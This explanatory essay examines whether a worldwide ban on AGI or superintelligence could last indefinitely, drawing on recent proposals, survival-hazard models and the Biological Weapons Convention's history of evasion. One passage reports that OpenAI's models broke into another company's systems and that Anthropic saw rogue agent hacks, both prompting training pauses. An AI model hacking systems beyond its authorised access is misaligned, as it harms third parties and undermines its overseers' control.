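# Could a global moratorium on advanced AI last indefinitely?

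## What would an indefinite moratorium on advanced AI be?

An indefinite moratorium on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a binding ban, with no fixed end date, on developing AI beyond a stated level. Researchers, campaigners and a few legislators proposed such bans in 2025 and 2026, mostly because they feared people would lose control of machines more capable than themselves. No government has adopted one.

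An indefinite moratorium also matters to forecasters. Anyone who gives some probability to human-level AI never arriving has to name something that would prevent it, and a worldwide ban that never ends is one of the few candidates. Whether a ban would last is a separate question from whether it would be wise, so someone can favour a ban and still expect it to fail within thirty years.

### What a ban would forbid

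Proposals usually set the limit at one of two levels of ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. A ban that covered only ASI would leave AGI legal, so even if the ban lasted forever, AGI could arrive during its first year.

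Companies use looser definitions. OpenAI counts as AGI any AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman is right, OpenAI has already built AGI by its own definition, and a ban would come too late to prevent it. Under the stricter definition, which requires "all or nearly all cognitive tasks", it remains unclear whether anyone has built AGI.

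Inspectors cannot measure either level in an unfinished AI system, so drafters set limits on training compute, which inspectors can count. Developers train a modern AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, adjusting the model's internal settings a little at a time until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of those arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which the rules forbid a training run or require monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes forbidding runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times that amount. Training compute is only a proxy for ability,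 since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

### A pause, a ban without an end date, and a ban that never ends

In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, including Elon Musk, asked AI laboratories to pause "for at least 6 months", according to Senator Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The pauses companies have made were shorter. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Both pauses were voluntary and bound no other company. A short pause delays the expected date of AGI by roughly the length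 of the pause, or not at all if a competitor was ahead.

An indefinite ban, like most statutes, stays in force until somebody acts to end it. The lack of an end date is weak evidence of how long a ban will last, because a ban without one can be ended in its fifth year as easily as a law with a fifty-year term.

A permanent ban is one that stays in force until humanity ends or building AGI is no longer possible. Drafters cannot guarantee this, because it depends on what later people do. A legislature can write "permanently" into a statute, but a later legislature can repeal it by an ordinary vote, and states can withdraw from a treaty or replace it. Every permanent ban would therefore begin as an indefinite one, and for the first few centuries nobody could tell whether it was permanent.

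### How a ban can end

| Ending | What happens | Does "AGI never built" come true? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate lifting | The parties decide that AI has become safe enough and end the ban on purpose | Almost certainly not |
| Lapse | The ban ends openly through repeal, expiry, withdrawal or collapse, whether or not AI has become safe | Probably not |
| Evasion | Someone builds the banned AI, secretly or outside the agreement, while the ban is formally in force | No |
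| Another route | Enhanced humans or emulated brains come to exceed ordinary human intelligence | Depends on the route |
| End of humanity | People die out from some cause other than AI while the ban holds | Yes |

Advocates and forecasters will judge the first of these endings differently. Most people who propose a ban would see lifting it once AI is safe as the goal. A forecaster asking whether AGI will ever exist would count it as a failure of the ban, hardly different from a lapse, since in both cases developers are free to go ahead. AGI might still never be built, if it turned out to be too hard or nobody wanted it any more, but the ban would deserve little of the credit.

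Evasion makes it harder to measure a ban by its years in force, because someone could be running AGI in secret while the treaty is still intact. A forecaster needs to count the ban as lasting only while it is both in force and obeyed.

The other routes are harder to classify. Enhancement means raising human intelligence, for instance by genetic selection or brain implants. An enhanced person is not an AI, so a world full of them is compatible with AGI never having existed. But they may soon build AGI, because they would presumably be better at AI research and at evading inspectors, though they would also make better inspectors. Brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. A good copy would perform at human level on every cognitive task, and since AGI is defined only by performance, an emulation seems to count. Yet it would not have been trained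 in the usual sense, so a limit on training compute might not cover it. A forecaster does best to decide whether emulations count as AGI before giving a probability.

A ban would count as permanent if a nuclear war or a pandemic killed everyone while it was in force. It would also count as permanent if some people survived but could never again make advanced chips, because they would never build AGI. Either outcome could happen without a ban, so a forecaster should separate that probability from whatever the ban adds. If an AI built in violation of the ban killed everyone, the case should be classed as evasion.

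### Duration in the main proposals

The best-known proposal is a one-sentence statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, counts more than 50,000 signatories. They would lift the prohibition only once scientists broadly agreed that developers would proceed "safely and controllably", and only with "strong public buy-in". The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met. Its preamble, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which excludes AI at human level. In the organisers' polling, 64% agreed with the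 statement and 5% supported the status quo. Because the statement includes conditions for lifting the ban, the 64% figure is weak evidence of support for a permanent one.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, drafted a treaty for such a prohibition. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of training, restrict research that leads towards ASI, and inspect chips to check that members comply. They want every country to join because a narrower pause would gain so little time. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years.

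Scher and colleagues present the halt as a postponement, "potentially decades" long, until researchers have solved the critical problems of alignment, or making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. ASI is the main target, but they would stop development before anyone creates AGI capable of automating AI research, since such a system could quickly lead to ASI. While it held, the treaty would therefore also ban at least the most consequential kind of AGI. They think their scheme would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time of writing, but concede that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will did not exist.

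Of these proposals, only the American bill explicitly aims for a permanent ban. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders' office said the bill would permanently ban developing or deploying ASI. It would also temporarily halt other advanced AI, until a new federal regulator had safety rules and a process for reviewing models in place. Individuals who broke the ban or the halt could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that normally means forced dissolution.

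The bill's reach depends on its definition of ASI, which is broader than the usual one. The published summary of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that matches humans is AGI, and "a broad range" is a lower bar than "all or nearly all". The press announcement sets a higher threshold, referring to systems that "surpass human intelligence". If the summary's wording became law, the permanent part of the bill would effectively ban AGI. Given Brockman's remark about Astra, it might even cover products already on sale, and the new agency would have to supervise the destruction of any ASI.

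The bill would apply only within the United States, but it would direct the government to seek agreements with other countries and use export controls to keep anyone from building ASI anywhere. It was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to an Associated Press report published in Fortune as *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (2026). Perrigo noted in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) that British lawmakers also have a bill to ban superintelligence.

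So none of these proposals is quite the permanent, worldwide ban on AGI that a forecaster needs to consider. The 2025 statement and the MIRI team's proposal would both allow their bans to be lifted. Sanders and Casar want a ban on ASI that could not be lifted, but they can legislate for only one country.

### The position in December 2026

No country or treaty currently imposes an indefinite moratorium on advanced AI. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who lead the two governments that matter most, ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). They did agree on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI to begin in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

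Nothing the United States and China have announced limits what either may build. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected their dialogue to include exchanging practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump told the United Nations in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). That same week 22 countries, led by Finland and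 Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development deliberately. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. They did not ask for a slowdown now, as Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Pachocki has since gone further, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", as quoted by Nolan. A means of slowing down falls well short of a ban, but a ban would need many of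 the same tools, above all a way for rivals to check on one another.

Britain's plan would not impose a halt either. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails, which cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI beneficial and out of the hands of bad actors. A developer could satisfy all four and still build AGI. The government will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before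 the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December.

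## How low must the yearly risk of failure be for a ban to last for ever?

No constant yearly risk of failure, however small, is low enough for a ban to last for ever. The risk has to keep falling, and quickly. But to prevent AGI, a ban only has to last until humanity ends or AGI becomes impossible to build.

### Hazard and survival

The hazard, h(t), is the probability per year that a ban still in force fails in year t. Failure here means either lapse or evasion. Survival, S(t), is the probability that the ban is still holding after t years. The philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, a paper on why old things tend to last, sets out the standard formula that links the two:

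S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du

H(t) is the total hazard, roughly the sum of the yearly hazards up to year t, and exp(−H) is e (about 2.718) to the power −H. The formula is exponential because a ban has to survive every year, so the yearly chances of survival multiply. At a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of surviving 100 years is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. The formula gives the same result, since the total hazard is 100 × 1% = 1 and exp(−1) is about 37%. Over 1,000 years the total hazard is 10, and the chance falls to about 0.0045%, or 1 in 22,000.

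| Constant hazard per year | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.0045% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.0045% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Cutting a constant yearly risk of failure to a tenth makes the ban last about ten times as long, but its chance of surviving still tends to zero over time. In *Survival Strategies*, a paper on how data, species or civilisations might last indefinitely, Eubanks (2008) puts the probability of surviving for ever at exactly zero whenever the yearly chance of survival is constant and below one. A constant risk also means that a ban never becomes more entrenched, so after 500 years its remaining life expectancy would be the same as on the day it began.

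### Why the total hazard must be finite

A ban has some chance of lasting for ever only if its total hazard over all time is finite. If the cumulative hazard H(t) levels off at some number, the survival probability S(t) levels off at exp(−that number), which is above zero. If H(t) grows without limit, S(t) tends to zero. Statisticians call the fraction that never fails the "cure fraction" (*Is there a cap on longevity?*, 2021), a term from medicine, where some patients never relapse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) reach the same condition for the survival of civilisation in *Existential Risk and Growth*.

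A falling hazard may still add up to an infinite total. Suppose the hazard at time t is a/(b+t), where a and b are positive constants. The hazard tends to zero, but its total up to time t is a × ln((b+t)/b), which grows for ever, though very slowly. The probability that the ban survives to time t is (b/(b+t)) to the power a, which also tends to zero.

Suppose the hazard starts at h₀ and falls exponentially at rate k, so that h(t) = h₀ × exp(−kt). The total hazard over all time is then h₀/k, so the ban has a probability of exp(−h₀/k) of lasting for ever. If h₀ and k are both 2%, that probability is 37%. Medical statisticians call this survival curve the defective Gompertz distribution and use it for patients who may be cured, as in *The Bivariate Defective Gompertz Distribution Based on Clayton Copula* (2020).

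All four hazards in this table start at 2% a year:

| How the hazard changes | Hazard after 100 years | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2% | 14% | 1 in 500 million | practically zero | 0 |
| 1/(50+t) | 0.67% | 33% | 4.8% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 50/(50+t)² | 0.22% | 51% | 39% | 37% | 37% |
| Exponential fall, k = 2% | 0.27% | 42% | 37% | 37% | 37% |

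The dividing line is between the second and third rows. A hazard that eventually falls in proportion to 1/t falls just too slowly for its total to be finite, but a fall in proportion to 1/t², or even to 1/t to the power 1.01, is fast enough.

A ban's hazard could fall over time as inspectors get better with practice, a taboo hardens, and the people who know how to build advanced AI retire. But the exponential case is demanding, because the hazard has to keep halving every 35 years, which puts it below one in a million per year after 500 years. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who has long written about nuclear risk, rejected that same figure as an estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war. In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he argued that it would imply deterrence could work for about a million years. A ban that had already held for five centuries might deserve more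 confidence than deterrence does, but perhaps not enough to justify a figure that low.

### What keeps the hazard from falling to zero

A ban cannot last for ever if part of the yearly risk stays constant, even if the rest keeps falling. Adding a constant risk of 0.1% a year to the exponential case lowers the chance of lasting 1,000 years from 37% to 14%, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years to about 1 in 60,000.

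The most likely source of such a floor is knowledge of how to build the banned technology. Hellman wrote in *Nuclear War* that even if governments eliminated every nuclear weapon, "we will always know how to build new ones", and that a war would create tremendous pressure to do so. The same applies to AI for as long as the published research survives and somebody can make chips. But knowledge can decay, and a ban that lasted for centuries might outlive the skills needed to break it. The yearly risk could then fall to zero, because nobody could build AGI any more.

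The condition is stricter when a ban can fail in more than one way. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026), a review of statistical methods, describes models in which the overall fraction that never fails is the product of the fractions for each cause. Suppose the total hazard of lapse, over all time, is 0.5, and the total for evasion is the same. Either risk alone would leave a 61% chance that the ban lasts for ever, and together they would leave 37%. If evasion instead carries a constant risk of 0.05% a year, that chance is zero, however secure the treaty is politically.

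A global ban also can't easily benefit from redundancy. Eubanks shows that if an archivist adds one independent copy of some data each year, the data has a 29% chance of lasting for ever even if each copy has a 50% chance of failing in any year, because it is lost only when every copy fails in the same year. But a single country or company can defeat a ban on AGI while all the others comply. Adding members to the treaty reduces the number of places where someone could build AGI legally, but it does not create spare copies of the ban. Redundancy could still help with enforcement, for instance if several inspectorates worked independently and any one of them could catch a violation.

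The yearly risk of failure might even rise. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival powers in which the AI frontier stays frozen but the supply of computing keeps growing, so a country that cheats can reach the frontier sooner the longer the pause lasts. In Gan's example, a follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. The other side then has less time to respond and must monitor more closely, until monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. This happens after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. These dates depend on assumed payoffs and on computing that doubles every six months, so they are poor forecasts of when a real treaty would fail. But the model gives forecasters a reason not to assume that a ban becomes safer as it ages.

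### Lasting until the danger is over

In the 1980s, Hellman argued in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* that deterrence made nuclear war a mathematical certainty, even if its probability varied with time. This is wrong as stated, because if the yearly probability falls fast enough, its sum over all years is finite and war may never happen. But his diagram is useful here. It shows armed peace as a state that the world can leave either for a global war with no way back or for a "world beyond war", which is also permanent.

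A ban on AGI has a similar rival endpoint, the end of humanity or of the ability to build AGI. Let q be the probability per year of reaching it. If q and h are both constant, the ban outlasts the danger with probability

q/(q+h)

With q at 0.1% and h at 1%, the chance is 9%. The ban's hazard, h, must be as low as q for even odds, and a ninth of q for a 90% chance. How low the risk must be therefore depends heavily on q.

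If only natural causes could end humanity, q would be tiny. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 870,000 per year, which would give a ban with a 1% yearly risk of failure a chance of at most about 1 in 8,700 of outlasting the danger. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reports Ord's much higher estimate of a 16.6% risk of existential catastrophe this century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.18% a year, which would give the ban a 15% chance. But Ord's figure includes the risk from AI, which q should exclude, so 0.1% is a fairly high value for q.

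The ban itself could change q. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that stagnation is not perfectly safe if risky technologies already exist, since further progress might have supplied remedies. For example, if a ban blocked AI that would have helped prevent pandemics, q would be higher than it might have been. But q would be lower if the inspections and cooperation behind the ban also made war less likely.

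The 9% overstates the chance of successful restraint. If q and h stay constant, the ban either fails or "wins" after 91 years on average, and nearly nine in ten of the "wins" come within the first 200 years. In most of those cases, people presumably died out before the ban had to last very long, which its supporters would be unlikely to call a success.

### After a lapse

So far any failure has counted as final, but a lapse leaves the world without a ban and, at first, without AGI. Governments might reimpose the ban after a scare, or developers might reach AGI first. A simple model has three states: the ban holds, the ban has lapsed, or AGI exists. The world can move back and forth between the first two. Evasion leads straight from a working ban to AGI, and the forecaster's question is resolved once AGI exists. The rival endpoint can end the process from either of the first two states.

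Let ℓ be the yearly rate of lapse, v the rate of evasion, r the rate at which governments reimpose a lapsed ban, and g the rate at which developers reach AGI during a lapse. The probability that nobody ever builds AGI is then

P(from a ban) = (q + ℓ × P(from a lapse)) / (q + ℓ + v)

P(from a lapse) = (q + r × P(from a ban)) / (q + r + g)

Each line weights the possible next events by how quickly they tend to happen. The following example uses illustrative rates to show how much a second chance helps. The 1% hazard consists of 0.8% for lapse and 0.2% for evasion, q stays at 0.1%, and governments take ten years on average to reimpose the ban.

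| Average time to AGI after a lapse | Chance that governments reimpose the ban first | Chance that nobody ever builds AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9% | 10% |
| 10 years | 50% | 15% |
| 50 years | 83% | 24% |

If AGI arrives within about a year of the ban lapsing, the model gives almost the same answer as treating every lapse as final. Such a quick arrival seems the more plausible case if the ban restrained training while companies kept making chips. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates that a laboratory whose computing doubles every six months could start a year late and repeat the same course of development using an eighth of its computing for research instead of half. Gan also cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that computing left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ended.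 A ban that also limited chip production would give governments more time to reinstate it after a lapse.

In the model, how long a single ban lasts is a separate question from how long AGI is delayed, though forecasters may confuse the two. A series of 60-year bans with short gaps between them could delay AGI for centuries, even though every ban eventually failed.

### When the hazard itself is uncertain

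Nobody knows what the yearly risk of failure would be for a global ban on advanced AI, because no such ban exists. Past treaties can suggest a rough figure for the first few decades, but no ban on a technology is nearly old enough to show what happens over a thousand years. A single best guess would understate the chance of very long survival, because uncertainty about the yearly risk raises that chance.

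Suppose the yearly risk of failure is constant but equally likely to be anything from zero to 2%. The average is 1%, yet the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 5%, about a thousand times higher than if the risk were known to be 1%. Nearly all of that 5% comes from the possibility that the risk is very low. As Ord explains, the longer something lasts, the more evidence there is against the higher risks, so an observer's estimate of the yearly risk falls even though the actual risk has not changed.

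This kind of uncertainty can reproduce the slowly falling hazard in the second table. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, which discusses why people undervalue delayed rewards, describes a result by Sozou. If the possible constant hazards are exponentially distributed with mean k, the average chance of surviving to time t is exactly 1/(1+kt). A mean of 2% gives the row labelled 1/(50+t), with a 4.8% chance of lasting 1,000 years and no chance of lasting for ever. If the forecaster is sure that the hazard exceeds some minimum above zero, the chance of survival eventually declines exponentially.

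So a ban has a chance of lasting for ever only in models where the total hazard is finite. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% weight to a constant hazard of 1%, 20% to a hazard of 1/(50+t), and 10% to the exponential fall from 2%. Only the exponential model has a finite total hazard, and it gives the ban a 37% chance of lasting for ever, so the overall chance is 10% × 37%, or 3.7%. Doubling the weight on that model would double the overall chance, but halving the constant hazard would not change it.

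The weight on the exponential model matters most and is also the hardest to learn about. Under the three models, a ban has similar chances of lasting a century (37%, 33% and 42%), so a hundred years of success would raise that weight only from 10% to 11.5%. Raising it to 79% would take roughly a thousand years of success. Anyone deciding in the 2020s therefore has to base the weight mainly on arguments about politics and technology.

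This conclusion softens once we allow for humanity ending, or AGI becoming impossible to build, before the ban fails. If q is 0.1% a year, the same mixture of models gives about a 13% chance that the ban outlasts the danger. The increase of about nine points comes mostly from worlds where the ban would eventually have failed, but one of these events happened first.

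## Why has the Biological Weapons Convention lasted, and what did it fail to stop?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans germ and toxin weapons, took effect in 1975, and no member has ever left. It is one of the closest precedents for an indefinite ban on AI because it forbids a whole category of technology and has no end date. But the Soviet Union, which helped write the treaty, violated it on an enormous scale for the first 17 years it was in force.

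### A treaty without inspectors

The United States had a working arsenal when it gave up biological weapons. By 1969 its armed forces had approved seven agents for use and could produce 650 tons of agent a month, according to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999). President Richard Nixon ended the offensive programme that November, while under pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The Geneva Protocol already banned using biological weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them.

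Britain had proposed a treaty to close that gap a few months before Nixon's announcement. Its draft would have banned research as well as weapons and allowed inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Milton Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* describes how American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The remaining text bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and transferring the weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. Vaccine makers need live pathogens, so the treaty prohibits only types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. Whether a fermenter is legal therefore depends on what its owner intends to do with it.

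The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2026), the treaty's small secretariat, counts 189 member states. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives 190, after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. Egypt and Syria are among four countries that have signed but not ratified, and Israel has done neither. The treaty has no end date, but Article XIII lets any member leave on three months' notice if it tells the UN Security Council which "extraordinary events" led it to leave. No member has used the clause, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026).

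### What members built in secret

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its germ weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, largely credits Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist whose advice the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, listened to. Ovchinnikov argued that genetic engineering would produce far better weapons and that the Americans were likely to build them. Several former weapons scientists thought he had little interest in weapons and mainly wanted money and power. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would refuse to fund ten medicines but would fully support one weapon.

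Many Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had ended their biological weapons programme. The Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists, who had no way to check, that the American programme was continuing. According to Leitenberg, the FBI and the US Army had encouraged this suspicion by using a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that a secret offensive programme had survived Nixon's announcement. The deception continued until mid-1971, and surviving Soviet documents do not show whether it influenced Moscow's decision to expand its own programme. Inspections might have reassured some of the doubters, though Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the American programme had ended.

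Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organisation that the Politburo set up in 1973 and 1974. Davis describes 52 sites and a workforce of probably at least 50,000, with perhaps another 15,000 people at the military's own laboratories. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any Biopreparat site. Leitenberg counts only 40 to 50 facilities in the whole programme. At least seven or eight were reserve factories that together could have started producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order to prepare for war.

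An accident nearly exposed the programme. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, killed 68 people. American officials suspected a weapons laboratory, but the biologist Matthew Meselson doubted it. Other scientists pointed out that the spores could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allows, as the National Security Archive recounts. The question took more than a decade to settle. Russian and American researchers spent two years interviewing survivors and studying health records, and traced the spores to a covert military facility, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. President Boris Yeltsin also admitted that an accident at a military weapons laboratory had caused the outbreak, the Jamestown Foundation noted.

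Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty entered into force. Perhaps 65,000 people worked on the programme, but it had stayed secret all that time, partly because few people were looking for it. Davis writes that after 1972 Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let their experts retire, and that a senior British official called the threat "nebulous" in 1979.

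Even then, the Soviet government did not stop. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo papers prove that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, under American pressure, and promised to abolish it, but he left the officers who ran it in their posts. Russia agreed that September to open its military sites, then let the talks on access fail. Three of those sites were still closed when Leitenberg was writing, and Russian officials under Vladimir Putin again say that the Soviet work was purely defensive.

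Iraq's programme was smaller but came closer to use. By Iraq's own account, the programme began by 1974, two years after the country signed the treaty. Davis reports that Iraq made about 380,000 litres of botulinum toxin and 84,250 litres of anthrax spores. According to Iraqi statements, it had 25 missiles with biological warheads ready to fire by the end of 1990. Iraq did not ratify the treaty until 1991, so most of this happened before it was fully bound, but UN inspectors believed that it secretly preserved its capability until 1995. The BWC gave the inspectors no power to investigate, and they could do so only because the Security Council had imposed inspections on Iraq after it lost a war.

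### The failed attempts to add inspections

Members began trying to repair this weakness in 1991, when they asked a group of experts whether verification was technically possible. Negotiators then spent years drafting a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty that would have required declarations and allowed visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. Negotiations stopped, and members did not seriously return to verification for 21 years.

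In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group to strengthen it, with compliance and verification among the group's seven topics. The group decides by consensus, so any country can block the result. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that delegates had agreed 93.5% of a draft report, at least informally, by the end of the August 2026 session. They had made less progress than this suggests, because the agreement is provisional until they adopt the whole text, and they had set aside some of the hardest disputes, including one over the role of consensus. They also disagreed about whether any future verification arrangements could be legally binding. Even if they adopt everything, members would get a scientific advisory body, a scheme for international assistance and another working group to keep discussing verification, but no inspectors.

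The group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on the 11th. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told delegates in a message that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance, as reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". At their annual meeting in December 2025, members could not agree even on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and they closed the three-day meeting on its first day, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

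Members also accuse one another of cheating, and without inspections the accusations are hard to prove or refute. The United States alleged in 2025 that Russia and North Korea were violating the treaty, and Russia has accused the United States of violating it through laboratories in Ukraine, as Finke notes. In October 2026, Russia and 17 other countries asked Guterres to review the UN's separate mechanism for investigating the use of chemical and biological weapons, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

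### Why nobody has left

One common explanation for the convention's survival is that biological weapons are not very useful. They act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the side that releases them, and a country with nuclear weapons already has a better deterrent. A faction in the Soviet defence ministry made roughly this argument in the late 1960s. Leitenberg writes that the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and found no evidence for the plague-carrying intercontinental missiles that Davis describes. But Davis also insists that the American programme had produced usable weapons, and the Soviet and Iraqi governments both thought their own programmes worth a great deal of money and risk. Doubts about the weapons' usefulness probably explain why most countries never started a programme, but they did not restrain governments in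 which the weapons had a determined advocate.

The effect of moral revulsion is harder to measure. Guterres credits the treaty with five decades of "collective efforts to reject the use of disease as a weapon", as quoted in Global Issues' *Biological weapons ‘must not only be unthinkable but also impossible’* (2025). The violators' behaviour is some evidence that revulsion mattered, since they all hid their programmes, and Moscow classified its germ programme more highly than its nuclear one. Revulsion may also help explain why no government has used the withdrawal clause. A government that gave notice would in effect have to tell the Security Council that it wanted to make weapons out of disease, and it would find it much easier to stay in the treaty and cheat.

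Members also give up very little by staying in. Most had no weapons programme to end, and they can continue defensive research without inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in the same year as the BWC, also had unlimited duration and let either side withdraw over "extraordinary events". But it restricted missile defences that the American government openly wanted, and the United States left in 2002. The two treaties had similar exit clauses, so the wording cannot explain why the BWC has lasted.

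The lack of checks may also have protected the treaty by sparing its members a confrontation. If inspectors had entered the Sverdlovsk laboratory in 1979, Moscow might have had to choose between confessing and leaving the treaty. North Korea faced something like that choice under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does have inspections. It announced its withdrawal in 1993 and again in 2003, the second time citing a resolution by the inspecting agency. But exposure does not always drive members out, since no country left the BWC when Yeltsin confessed in 1992. That is weak evidence about what exposure would have done in 1979, because by 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia wanted Western help, so confessing carried relatively little risk.

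The treaty seems to have lasted mainly because members gave up little by joining and faced weak checks, so even violators stayed. Doubts about the weapons' value and revulsion at them better explain why so few countries built them. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, argues that the treaty also deserves a large share of the credit for that small number. He may be right, since a shared rule gives governments a reason not to start a program and a standard to cite when they press a suspected violator. But nobody knows how many countries would have built biological weapons without the treaty.

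### A surviving treaty and actual restraint

The BWC has stayed in force for 51 years, but evasion was under way before it took effect. A forecaster who counts a ban as lasting only while it is both in force and obeyed would therefore conclude that the BWC failed from the start.

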